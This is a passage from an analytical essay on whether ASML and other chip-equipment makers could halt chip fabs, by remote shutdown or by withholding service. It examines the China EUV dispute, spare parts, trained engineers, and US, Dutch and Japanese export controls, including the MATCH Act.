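Later retellings made the claim firmer. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* says that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch, and that it had run the simulations. Bloomberg's sources spoke of an ability to force a shutdown, and they attributed the simulations to the Dutch government. That ability wouldn't require a special device. Richard Gordon, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out to The Register that ASML regularly updates its software remotely and could shut machines down the same way.

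ASML can therefore very likely stop an EUV machine that is connected and accepts its updates. It is much less certain that ASML could stop one in a fab that an invader had seized, because the invader could unplug the network and refuse updates. The command would have to arrive before the fab fell, perhaps in response to a warning that turned out to be false. ASML could avoid this problem by building machines that stop unless they regularly receive a signal, but then a broken cable could halt production at TSMC in peacetime. No public evidence shows which design ASML has, if it has either, or whether it has ever tried it on a customer's machine.

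Two analysts doubted that a switch would add much. Andrew Buss of the research firm IDC told The Register that the machines would probably not last long without the manufacturers' support anyway, and Gordon asked why anyone would bother to disable them. Gordon also noted that China could still obtain a disabled machine and reverse-engineer it, which is why people talk of booby traps. Buss said it would not surprise him if ASML's export licences required a kill switch, but he was guessing.

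### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

In 2026 ASML had to show that it knew where all its EUV machines were. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told its leaders of a concern that one had reached China, where export controls have never allowed ASML to sell any. Hawkins and Leonard first reported this for Bloomberg on 19 June, in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. ASML denied that a machine had reached China, and said that it had not shipped China any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" either.

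After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had begun circulating a document in Washington with the title "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Hawkins and Leonard reviewed it. It lists 314 EUV machines in operation around the world and 26 that customers or ASML have taken out of use, none of them in China. ASML makes two further claims in it:

- It can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines.
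- Customers cannot remove, transport or relocate a machine without ASML, because of the special handling it requires.

TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) describes this as an ability to track every EUV machine in real time, which goes further than the quoted words. An alarm for lost connectivity tells ASML only that a machine has lost its connection, which could be due to theft, a power failure or the chip maker unplugging the network. Somebody has to look to find out which. ASML's engineers on site would notice within a day that a 180-tonne scanner had gone. ASML therefore relies at least as much on its staff as on its network to know where its working machines are.

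The 26 retired machines, about one in thirteen of the 340 on ASML's list, are harder to vouch for because a machine that nobody is running presumably sends no signal whose loss could raise an alarm. ASML has to rely on records and on its control over how these machines are moved or taken apart. The published account of the document doesn't give their locations or condition. A machine pieced together from spare parts would never have been on the network.

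Senior American officials told Hawkins and Leonard anonymously that they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. If the allegation is true, the transport equipment would weaken the claim that nobody can move a machine without ASML's help. ASML denied the shipments. The officials refused several requests for proof, saying it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of an actual EUV machine in China.

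Anyone who got a machine to China would still have to assemble and align it without the usual crew, then find a new collector mirror every few weeks. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports ASML's argument that a machine could hardly travel, let alone operate, without its knowledge. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that one had reached China, given the cargo planes, installation, calibration and service that a machine requires.

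These arguments are strong against a hidden machine that produces chips in quantity, weaker against one run occasionally in a laboratory, and barely apply to one taken apart for engineers to study. China has people who could learn from a disassembled machine. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype EUV machine. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that the American concern may reflect Chinese engineering progress with older tools rather than any lapse by ASML.

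Neither side has published its evidence. ASML showed its document to officials, and the public knows of it through Bloomberg's reporting. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that customs could investigate such matters but that the government had not started an investigation into the American allegations. At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues knew of no public evidence for the accusation. According to Gore-Langton, American officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence. Based on what is known, it is very unlikely that a production machine is running in China without ASML's knowledge, but outsiders cannot rule out a retired or incomplete machine there.

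### Why a switch differs from absent engineers

A remote shutdown would take effect within minutes, whereas withdrawing service would reduce output over weeks, which leaves time to negotiate or change course. A shutdown also affects only machines that already work, so it would not help a government that wanted only to hold back new capacity.

The speed of a remote shutdown also makes it hard to disguise. If every EUV machine in a fab stopped in the same minute, the chip maker would immediately suspect ASML, whereas a lack of service engineers may look like a visa problem or a staff shortage for a while. The visibility of a shutdown is useful to a government that wants to deter an invasion, but awkward for one that wants to apply pressure quietly.

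Others could also steal control of a remote shutdown switch. A government-funded study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, rated the country's chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, as reported in *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference* (James, 2026). Spies who broke into ASML's systems today would mainly be after designs. If those systems could also stop customers' machines, the same break-in might let them halt production at TSMC. Spies could not take control of the service engineers in the same way, because there are thousands of them and they would notice strange orders.

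A shutdown could also happen by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a bad update stopped all 314 working EUV machines, the loss would be about €900 million a day, based on ASML's low estimate of €2,000 a minute for each machine. But chip makers would probably not all install an update at once, and they could test it on one machine first.

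A chip maker that distrusted ASML, or the governments that might give ASML orders, could use the same precautions against a deliberate shutdown. It could disconnect its scanners and inspect each update before installing it. In the illustration above, it would lose about six days of production a year, provided that the engineers kept coming.

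## Why a chip maker cannot easily replace the toolmaker's service

A chip maker that disconnects its scanners loses little as long as the toolmaker's engineers keep coming. If the engineers stop coming, it has to find parts, software, instructions and skills elsewhere. Some are easy to replace, but others may take a decade.

### What a field-service monopoly is

A toolmaker has a field-service monopoly over a machine if nobody else, including the owner, can restore the machine to specification within a given time and at a price the owner would pay. Firms that work with the toolmaker's permission, such as TRUMPF on ASML's drive lasers, count as part of the toolmaker here. The time limit matters because almost every toolmaker has a monopoly over repairs due the next morning, but few would have one if others had thirty years to make the repair.

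A chip maker can depend on a toolmaker for service even when the toolmaker has no monopoly on selling machines. Lam Research competes with Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials to sell etching machines, but once a fab owns one of Lam's, Tokyo Electron's engineers are of little use when it breaks. Conversely, a company could be the only seller of a machine that its customers easily repair themselves.

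ASML has a monopoly on sales of EUV machines and apparently on their service too. Particle.news' *U.S. Officials Tell ASML They Fear an EUV Lithography Machine* reports that ASML showed US officials a document in 2026 saying that nobody can repair an EUV machine without ASML's specialized help. ASML had a reason to put this strongly, though.

The US Supreme Court distinguished between the two monopolies in its 1992 antitrust decision *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*. Kodak had strong competitors in both photocopiers and microfilm equipment. Independent firms also repaired Kodak's machines, often for less than Kodak charged. In the mid-1980s Kodak stopped selling these firms spare parts and got outside manufacturers to agree not to sell to them either. The firms sued.

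Kodak argued that a company without power over equipment sales could not have power over repairs, because buyers would avoid a brand whose service cost too much. By six votes to three, the Court refused to treat this as a rule of law and let the case go to trial. A customer who already owned an expensive machine might accept higher service prices for a long time before paying to replace it, and few buyers could estimate the lifetime cost of repairs in advance. Kodak controlled nearly all the parts for its machines and 80% to 95% of the servicing. The independent firms later won at trial.

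Both of the Court's reasons apply more strongly to lithography machines, which cost far more than photocopiers and, for EUV, have no rival. The case also shows that a company can monopolize service by controlling parts alone. The independent firms had the skills to repair Kodak's machines, but they lost customers when they could not get the parts. Kodak still sold parts to owners who did their own repairs, so a large customer could escape the monopoly by training its staff. A brake on AI compute that relies on withholding service would have to prevent this too.

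### Spare parts

ASML buys most of the parts in its machines from other companies, and Gilli and colleagues count about 5,000 of these suppliers. A chip maker cut off by ASML could therefore try to buy parts from them directly, as the independent firms did with Kodak's suppliers.

Buying parts from another supplier works best where several companies make the same part. The excimer laser in a DUV scanner comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a US bill that would restrict the servicing of machines in China, says a Beijing company, RSLaser, could perhaps supply a replacement. It also describes a busy trade in unauthorized parts made from leaked designs.

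A leaked drawing is probably enough to make a valve or a bracket, but not a Zeiss mirror, because it doesn't contain the polishing and coating process that gives the mirror its value. Zeiss could sell mirrors directly to a chip maker, but it is unlikely to do so against the wishes of ASML, which buys its mirrors for every new EUV machine. The governments that stopped ASML would probably stop Zeiss too.

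A fab also depends on someone to repair the parts it removes. ASML's *Strengthening our customers' trust*, an account of its service business from about 2022, mentions local repair centres that make repairs cheaper. These centres are useful to a chip maker planning for a cut-off, because some of the repair equipment and the people who know how to use it are already nearby.

Stockpiling parts can keep a fab running for a while, but the fab would need a very large stock of EUV collector mirrors. Each machine needs a new one about every 39 days, or roughly nine a year. A fab with 20 machines would use about 190 a year, so a two-year reserve would take more than 370, unless the fab could clean or recoat its old ones. It could extend the reserve by replacing mirrors less often and accepting slower exposures. A two-year stock is much easier to hold for parts that fail once in ten years.

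A fab can also strip some machines to keep others going. Suppose it has 100 machines, each with five modules that nobody else can supply, and that each module has a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year. If the fab lets a machine die whenever one of its modules fails, the number still working after *t* years is about

100 × e^(−5 × 0.1 × t)

which leaves 22 after three years. If it moves good modules from dead machines into machines that need them, it loses about one machine for every failure of the commonest kind, and the number is about

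100 × e^(−0.1 × t)

which leaves 74. These figures are illustrative. The real gain would be smaller, since fitting a used module means aligning it again, and that is some of the hardest work in the fab. Stripping also does nothing for parts that wear out in weeks. Even so, a chip maker with many machines of the same model can get through a shortage of parts much better than one with three or four.

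### Software, manuals and tooling

A scanner's own software keeps running after a cut-off, but the fab may lack the software and access rights that engineers use to find faults. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* notes that ASML holds the tools and proprietary knowledge for servicing DUV machines in China. The machines also produce data that even the fabs running them can't see, according to *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years of experience in lithography.

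Anyone who took over the servicing would need to extract this data or find faults by trial and error. Extracting it would mean reverse-engineering a computer that the chip maker owns and can examine for as long as it likes. A competent team with a few scanners to experiment on would probably need months, or perhaps a year or two, though nobody has published such an attempt. Objections from the chip maker's lawyers might be a bigger obstacle than the technical work, unless its government had told it to go ahead.

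Manuals are the easiest thing to copy, and a chip maker that expected to lose service from ASML's engineers would save everything on ASML's customer website. But some manuals for the hardest repairs may never reach customers. In ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), one of its engineers also said that a lot of what they know from experience "can't be captured in a procedure". ASML was then testing headsets that let an expert pass on such knowledge by watching a colleague's repair and talking them through it.

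Special tooling includes the frames that hold a heavy module while engineers lift it out, and the instruments that check its position when it goes back in. A good machine shop could copy a lifting frame within weeks. The instruments for aligning EUV optics are harder to copy because they have to be more accurate than the machine they check. A chip maker with a set in its fab could keep using it, at least until it needed calibration.

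### Trained people

ASML's service workforce is by far the best documented in the industry. It has roughly 10,000 customer-support staff, with more than 1,000 at its headquarters in Veldhoven and up to 9,000 nearer to customers. In about 2022 it had more than 6,000 machines in customers' fabs, or fewer than two support staff per machine. Staffing one post day and night takes at least four people, so on average each person on shift looks after several machines, though EUV scanners take far more attention than old DUV ones. For the drive lasers, TRUMPF has its own training and spare-parts centres in Ditzingen in Germany, in Taiwan and elsewhere.

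Revenue from this work is rising fast. ASML earned €2.762 billion from service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. That was about 30% of its total revenue of €9.326 billion, up from about 25% in 2025, and four such quarters would bring in about €11 billion. ChinaTalk writes that non-American toolmakers earn up to 25% of their income from servicing machines in China. That can't be right for ASML, which earned about that share from service and upgrades in all countries together.

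A chip maker can train its own service engineers or hire the toolmaker's. Gilli and colleagues report that a customer-support engineer trains for close to a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. A chip maker would therefore need about a year at least to train beginners, as well as someone to teach them and a machine to practise on. Its existing equipment engineers would start well ahead of beginners.

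A chip maker could get trained engineers quickly by hiring them from the toolmaker. If contracts and the law allowed it, an engineer who left ASML on Friday could work on the same scanner for the chip maker on Monday. ASML has also made its local staff more useful to a new employer. Since 2019 it has moved responsibility from Veldhoven to its regional teams under a policy it calls "Field Self-Sufficiency", according to its account of the service business. During the pandemic ASML could no longer fly in specialists, so the regional teams had to manage without them. After doing so through 2020 and 2021, they could manage better than before if they changed employer, although in those years they still had ASML's parts, software and advice.

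### Experience from other fabs

A toolmaker learns from every fab it serves, while a chip maker learns only from its own. ASML's account of its service business describes how engineers at a TSMC fab, F15B, investigated why some immersion scanners were down so much. They found that cleaning the immersion hood, which holds the film of water under the lens, took more than 300 hours each month. Small fibres from the wafers collected there and could cause defects. The engineers designed a cleaning wafer that could run through the machine during production, which solved 80% of the contamination problems. According to ASML, the fab's output rose by 1,700 wafers a day. ASML then planned to take the method to other customers, who would not have to find the cause themselves.

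The number of machines a company services matters even more for rare faults. If a fault occurs on each machine once in 20 years on average, ASML, with 314 EUV machines in operation, would see it about 16 times a year. A chip maker with 20 machines would see it once a year, and one with five machines once in four years. Engineers at the company with five machines might have forgotten the last case, or left, by the time of the next. An EUV machine has many possible faults of this kind, and in the earlier illustration a few hard repairs caused most of the lost time.

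The same arithmetic makes DUV service in China look easier to replace. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has 350 ASML immersion scanners, which is more than the number of EUV machines operating worldwide. If a single Chinese company serviced all of them, it would see a fault that occurs once every 20 years on each machine about 17 times a year, more often than ASML sees an equally rare fault on EUV. The company would still need access to the machine data and would have to persuade rival fabs to share their problems.

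In an essay, @lithos_graphein warns that if the bill forced ASML out, a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could take over the scanners, take them apart, and learn from their data how ASML develops its machines. The author values the fleet at more than $25 billion. The author strongly opposes the bill, and the argument may exaggerate how much one can learn about building a machine by servicing it. It is more convincing on the narrower question of whether someone could learn to service the scanners.

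### Substitution times compared

How long a fab would need to replace the toolmaker's service depends on how good the replacement has to be. A sensible standard is keeping most of its machines near their old uptime without the toolmaker. Nobody appears to have measured how long this would take for any kind of machine, so the times below are rough inferences from the evidence beside them. That evidence includes the 13 years ASML took to turn a working EUV prototype into a product, according to Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026).

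| Kind of machine | Evidence (sourced) | Substitution time (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML is the only seller and Zeiss the only source of optics. Engineers train for close to a year (Gilli and colleagues). Prototype to product took 13 years (Takshashila). | One to three years for most repairs, if parts are in stock; ten years or more including all parts |
| DUV lithography | Engineers in China know the machines, and lasers have more than one maker (ChinaTalk). ASML holds the service tools and knowledge (Domino Theory). | Months for most repairs; two to five years or more for optics and stages |
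| Etching | Several toolmakers compete. Chinese machines are at or near the level that advanced chips need (ChinaTalk). | Six months to two years |
| Deposition | As for etching (ChinaTalk). | Six months to two years |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA leads the market, and the Japanese company Lasertec has a near-monopoly on one kind of EUV mask inspection (Gilli and colleagues). | One to four years; longer for EUV masks |

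Etching and deposition have the shortest times because a fab can give up on the machine and buy another. ChinaTalk expects Chinese replacements to process fewer wafers an hour and doubts that Chinese companies could build enough of them quickly. A fab would also have to spend months tuning its process to the new machine, but after that it would no longer need the old toolmaker.

These estimates assume that the rest of the industry keeps selling to the fab. If every toolmaker stopped at once, the same engineers would have to learn everything at the same time, and the fab's recovery would depend on its slowest substitution. Some machines that seem replaceable could also prove hard to replace. Gilli and colleagues say that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for coating and developing the photoresist that EUV machines expose, so an EUV line without Tokyo Electron's help would have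 serious problems even if its scanners ran perfectly.

### The engineers in China

China is the best place to test whether toolmakers' staff are the hard part of their service to replace, because American law already bars Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so, and ChinaTalk points out that both hire field-service engineers directly in China instead of sending them from the Netherlands or Japan. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies.

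If ASML and Tokyo Electron had to leave, these engineers would stay, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay. ASML requires applicants for such jobs to be legally authorized to work with controlled technology, but ChinaTalk doubts that this changes much, asking what Mandarin-speaking engineer who isn't Chinese would apply for a job in Shanghai. ASML probably sends specialists from abroad for some difficult work, and the fabs would lose them. A country with no EUV machines also has no local engineers experienced in keeping one in production, so the argument applies to DUV machines but hardly to EUV.

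ChinaTalk therefore expects parts to be the greater difficulty, as did the independent firms in the Kodak case. A Chinese engineer who left ASML could replace an exhausted laser on an ASML scanner just as well the next day, but would need a new laser to install. Whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver one would depend on how governments wrote and enforced the ban.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event in the United States in November 2026 that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody would at once start servicing its machines under another name. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs using their machines were still running normally. The Chinese news site Guancha reported his remarks in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), whose title says that Chinese fabs would run normally even without ASML's service.

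Fouquet was arguing against the bill, which would cost his company a lot of money, and he named neither the peers nor the fabs. "Running normally" could also describe a fab whose uptime had dropped by ten points. His claim seems to conflict with ASML's claim, in a document of the same year, that nobody could repair an EUV machine without the company. Both can be true, since the scanners in China are DUV machines and many people there know them well. But ASML made each claim when it suited the company, so neither is strong evidence without figures on uptime.

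### Owning a machine and running it

In July 2026, Gilli and colleagues set out the general case for dependence while discussing the suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China. They argued that having the machine would not enable its buyers to run it well, because they would lack ASML's maintenance skills, its relationships with suppliers, and its knowledge of how the machine's parts work together, which it built up through years of trial and error. Three of the group have worked on security and defence, and none has worked for ASML, as far as their biographies show.

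An EUV machine cannot make chips without matching materials. A few companies based in Japan, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make most of the photoresist that fabs use for EUV production. Two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for the masks. Each supplier has tuned its product to the machine over years, so a country making its own versions would have to get them all to work together.

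This part of the argument is strong for a smuggled machine in China, but it doesn't apply to withholding service from a company like TSMC, which already has the resists, the mask blanks and engineers who have run EUV machines for years. The argument about maintenance does apply, but it is backed by less evidence: the size of ASML's workforce, the year of training, and the engineer who felt a warp in a cooling hose. The hose story shows that some of the skill comes from hands-on experience, but it also suggests that a chip maker could get that skill by hiring the engineer.

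The main evidence on the other side is a December 2025 Reuters report on a prototype EUV machine. Scientists had built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen with the help of former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered older machines. According to Reuters, the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, although the EurAsian Times retold the report as proof that China had already made the technological leap. The government wanted chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. They named the optics, which Zeiss makes for ASML, as a main difficulty.

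The prototype weakens Gilli and colleagues' argument on one point, since a few former employees evidently took a great deal of knowledge with them. Servicing a finished machine takes less knowledge than building one, so a chip maker that hired many of ASML's field engineers and let them learn on its own working machines should get further in a year or two than the Shenzhen team did in several. But the optics also delayed the Shenzhen team, and a chip maker without ASML would need the same mirrors once its spares ran out.

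China has also made progress with lithography machines that need less exotic parts. In July, Sterling reported on the launch of an advanced Chinese-made machine (*China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, 2026). That month, Takshashila judged that Chinese substitutes for ASML's machines were not yet ready for production. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says that even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs, and concludes that good technology doesn't guarantee success.

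## How export controls restrict servicing

How soon a Chinese fab has to learn this depends on what several governments allow toolmakers to do. Lawmakers designed export controls mainly for goods that cross a border. A repair combines goods with software, advice and a person's work, and the law treats these differently, so a government can block one part of a repair without restricting the rest.

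### Parts, software and advice

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They govern "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Technology means information for developing, making or using a product, which includes repair manuals and may include a specialist's advice over the telephone. American-made items remain subject to the regulations anywhere in the world, so a spare part from California is still covered after five years in a warehouse in Taiwan.

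An exporter may need a licence for items on the BIS control list, which includes machines for making advanced chips, along with their software and technology. Since October 2022, an exporter has also needed a licence to send any part, even an ordinary screw, that they know will help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. "Advanced" means, roughly, processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM. BIS normally refuses the licence if a Chinese company owns the fab.

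This rule is the main restriction on servicing by Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. Their software, their manuals and many of their parts are American, so they can do very little for such a fab without sending it something that needs a licence.

### American engineers abroad

A Japanese machine with Japanese parts may contain nothing these rules cover, so an American engineer could once repair it in a Chinese fab without a licence. BIS closed that gap in October 2022 with a rule on "US persons", a term that covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule required them to get a licence to ship or service even wholly foreign items for a fab making advanced chips in China. For example, an American working for ASML in Shanghai needed a licence to repair a Dutch scanner at such a fab.

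The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the rule on a decades-old power to stop Americans from helping others develop weapons of mass destruction. During the public consultation, one commenter pointed out that no ally had told its own citizens that helping a Chinese fab make advanced chips could count as helping to develop such weapons. BIS (2023) replied that it had revised the rule to avoid unduly hindering Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

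The revision that took effect in November 2023 exempts Americans who work for ASML or Tokyo Electron from this rule's licence requirement, but not those who work for a Chinese chip maker or a Chinese-owned repair firm. The exemption covers only individuals, so Lam, which is itself a US person, is still bound by the rule.

The rule therefore matters most to a fab that wants to hire the toolmaker's engineers after a cut-off. An American who left ASML for a job at an advanced Chinese fab would need a licence, but a Chinese or Dutch colleague would not, so the rule has little effect on ASML's mostly local staff in China.

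### Named companies and foreign goods

The Entity List names foreign companies to which nobody may send items covered by US export regulations without a licence. It includes the chip makers SMIC and YMTC, as well as Huawei, which designs chips and wants to make them. The list restricts the supply of items, so it does not by itself stop a Dutch engineer from repairing a machine at SMIC with Dutch parts.

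How much US export controls restrict servicing depends on when they cover foreign products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two main tests, one of which adds up a product's controlled American content. A product bound for China normally falls under the regulations if that content exceeds 25% of its value. In October 2023 BIS cut the threshold to zero for one class of lithography machine, which includes two of ASML's older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It exempted machines from a country that controls them itself.

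The other test, the foreign direct product rule, can reach goods with no American content. It covers foreign products made directly with US software or technology, or in a factory whose main equipment was itself made that way. In 2020 BIS used it to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making chips that Huawei had designed. Some versions also cover a product if the chips inside it meet this test. Because almost all chip designers use American software, these versions can reach nearly anything with electronics in it.

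In December 2024 BIS applied a rule of this kind to chip-making equipment for certain Chinese fabs, but it exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. That exemption is a large part of why ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service machines that their American competitors may not.

### What Dutch and Japanese licences cover

The Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, in September 2023. A year later it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences for these two models, and that it expected no effect on its financial outlook. The Dutch rules also cover software and technology for using a controlled scanner, and can cover parts specially designed for one.

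Accounts differ on what this has meant for service. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of that year. But in June 2026 the Vandenberg Coalition, arguing for stricter controls in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), complained that allied companies were still servicing machines in China that contained American technology. In November 2026 ASML's chief executive spoke as if leaving the Chinese fabs were still only a possibility.

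The accounts are consistent if the Dutch government has decided case by case, refusing or shortening some licences and granting others. Official statements show only that ASML needs Dutch permission to send certain things to China. The conditions on individual licences are confidential. The Netherlands has no rule like the American one on US persons, so a Dutch engineer who repairs a scanner in China with parts and manuals already there probably needs no licence for the work itself.

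Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment since July 2023, and its general export law covers technology for using listed equipment. Like the Dutch rules, these controls apply mainly to what leaves the country.

### One repair under three laws

Suppose an ASML NXT:1980i immersion scanner stops in an SMIC fab that makes advanced chips because the discharge chamber in its laser has worn out. The new chamber would come from San Diego, where the laser's maker, Cymer, is based. The fab might instead fit a laser from Gigaphoton in Japan.

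| Step | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese engineer employed by ASML finds the fault | No licence for the engineer | Probably none for the work itself | None |
| An American colleague at ASML helps | No personal licence since November 2023 | Probably none for the work itself | None |
| A specialist in Veldhoven sends repair instructions | Licence if the instructions contain controlled US technology | Licence if they count as controlled technology | None |
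| Cymer ships a new chamber from San Diego | Licence, normally refused | None, unless the chamber goes by way of the Netherlands | None |
| Gigaphoton ships a laser instead | Usually exempt, unless it has too much US content | None | Licence if the laser is on Japan's list |
| ASML sends a software update from Veldhoven | Licence if the update contains enough US software | Licence if the software is controlled | None |

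These answers follow from the general rules, and a special condition in a licence could change any of them. They suggest that the engineer can identify the fault and may legally fix it, but the repair stops because the replacement chamber is in California. If the worn part were a Dutch valve, the repair would depend on the Dutch government. A repair that only involved cleaning and realigning a sensor might not need a licence.

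The current rules therefore restrict ASML's servicing most where the machine depends on American suppliers, and they hardly restrict its engineers' labour. Some members of Congress want to extend the controls to labour, advice and training, regardless of the toolmaker's country.

### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. A companion bill, S. 4281, followed in the Senate as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bills aim to make the Dutch and Japanese rules match the American ones.

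The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) names 15 Chinese firms in its preamble. Five are chip companies: SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The other ten make or supply chip-making equipment. The binding part covers any facility that one of the five owns or controls, or ever did. It also covers facilities of Chinese toolmakers and of their partners in joint ventures or research agreements, and every other fab in China that makes advanced chips, except existing ones that foreign companies own and run.

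The bill defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training, technical assistance and sharing good maintenance practice, "whether in-person or remote". The definition would cover all the remote help described earlier, as well as teaching a customer's engineers to do the work themselves.

The original bill gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. If an ally had still not complied, the United States would do three things:

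- claim jurisdiction over the listed machines and their components from that country and apply its own controls to them;
- require a licence for servicing any covered item in a covered facility, and refuse every application;
- prohibit exports of all covered items from that country to those facilities.

Almost anything could be a covered item. The definition includes foreign products that have "more than zero percent" controlled American content, or that contain a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. A Dutch circuit board with one ordinary chip on it would probably qualify.

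The bill's servicing restrictions would also apply outside the advanced fabs. It calls for "countrywide controls" on listed machines, which in this version include every DUV immersion scanner, and defines these controls to include a policy of refusing service. Read literally, this would end ASML's service on immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs that make older chips for cars and washing machines.

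### From refusal to a licence

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder version within weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) still requires a licence for servicing, but it no longer requires officials to refuse one. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported this change in April, along with the fact that the narrower bill still barred foreign firms from selling to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT for facilities where Washington already forbids American tools. The bill no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, and it dropped the clause on facilities that a named firm had ever owned. It also removed a blanket ban on tools for etching at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

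| | Introduced in April | House committee text, April | Deal reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Servicing in covered fabs | Licence, always refused | Licence, with no instruction to refuse | US permission needed |
| Exports to covered fabs if an ally does not comply | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not reported |
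| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Not reported |

The milder servicing clause may change less than it seems, because the committee text still prohibits the export of covered items to these fabs. In the imagined repair, ASML might get a licence for its engineer to replace a Dutch valve but be unable to send the valve. A fab could use parts already in China only until they ran out. The Commerce Department could write the regulations so that a servicing licence covered the necessary parts, but the text does not require this.

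The bill is also unclear about how officials should judge servicing applications. It would have agencies certify that they review exports under a "presumption of denial" and, in the next line, that they review servicing "under the same standard". This could mean that servicing licences face the same presumption, or only that American and allied governments must apply one standard to all companies. The second reading is more likely because elsewhere the bill applies the presumption to exports but not to servicing, though a hostile official could still argue for the first.

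Under a licence requirement, the Commerce Department can allow service one year and refuse it the next without a new law. ChinaTalk wrote that no future administration could undo the stricter bill's controls on its own. A future administration also couldn't remove the licence requirement on its own, at least until the law expires after five years, but it could change which applications it approves.

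### Into the defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which kept the 240 days and the servicing licence and added that officials should consult allies when choosing which machines and fabs to list.

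In July the Senate's draft included the MATCH Act and two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad. All three still faced significant opposition in the technology industry (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing quickly objected to them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In August three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, pressed the House leadership to keep the bills in, while Semafor reported that the White House opposed them.

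On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle among the negotiators by approving the addition of all three chip measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called this a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and, citing Bloomberg, that the full defence package was expected within days.

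The reported deal gives allies 150 days, as in the original bill, and requires US permission for servicing, as in the committee's version. Faisal describes the softer servicing rule as the result of negotiations, but the House committee had already adopted it in April. As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. If he signed it on 31 December, the Netherlands and Japan would have until 30 May 2027 under the 150-day deadline, or until late August under the committee's 240 days.

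### Reach and fairness

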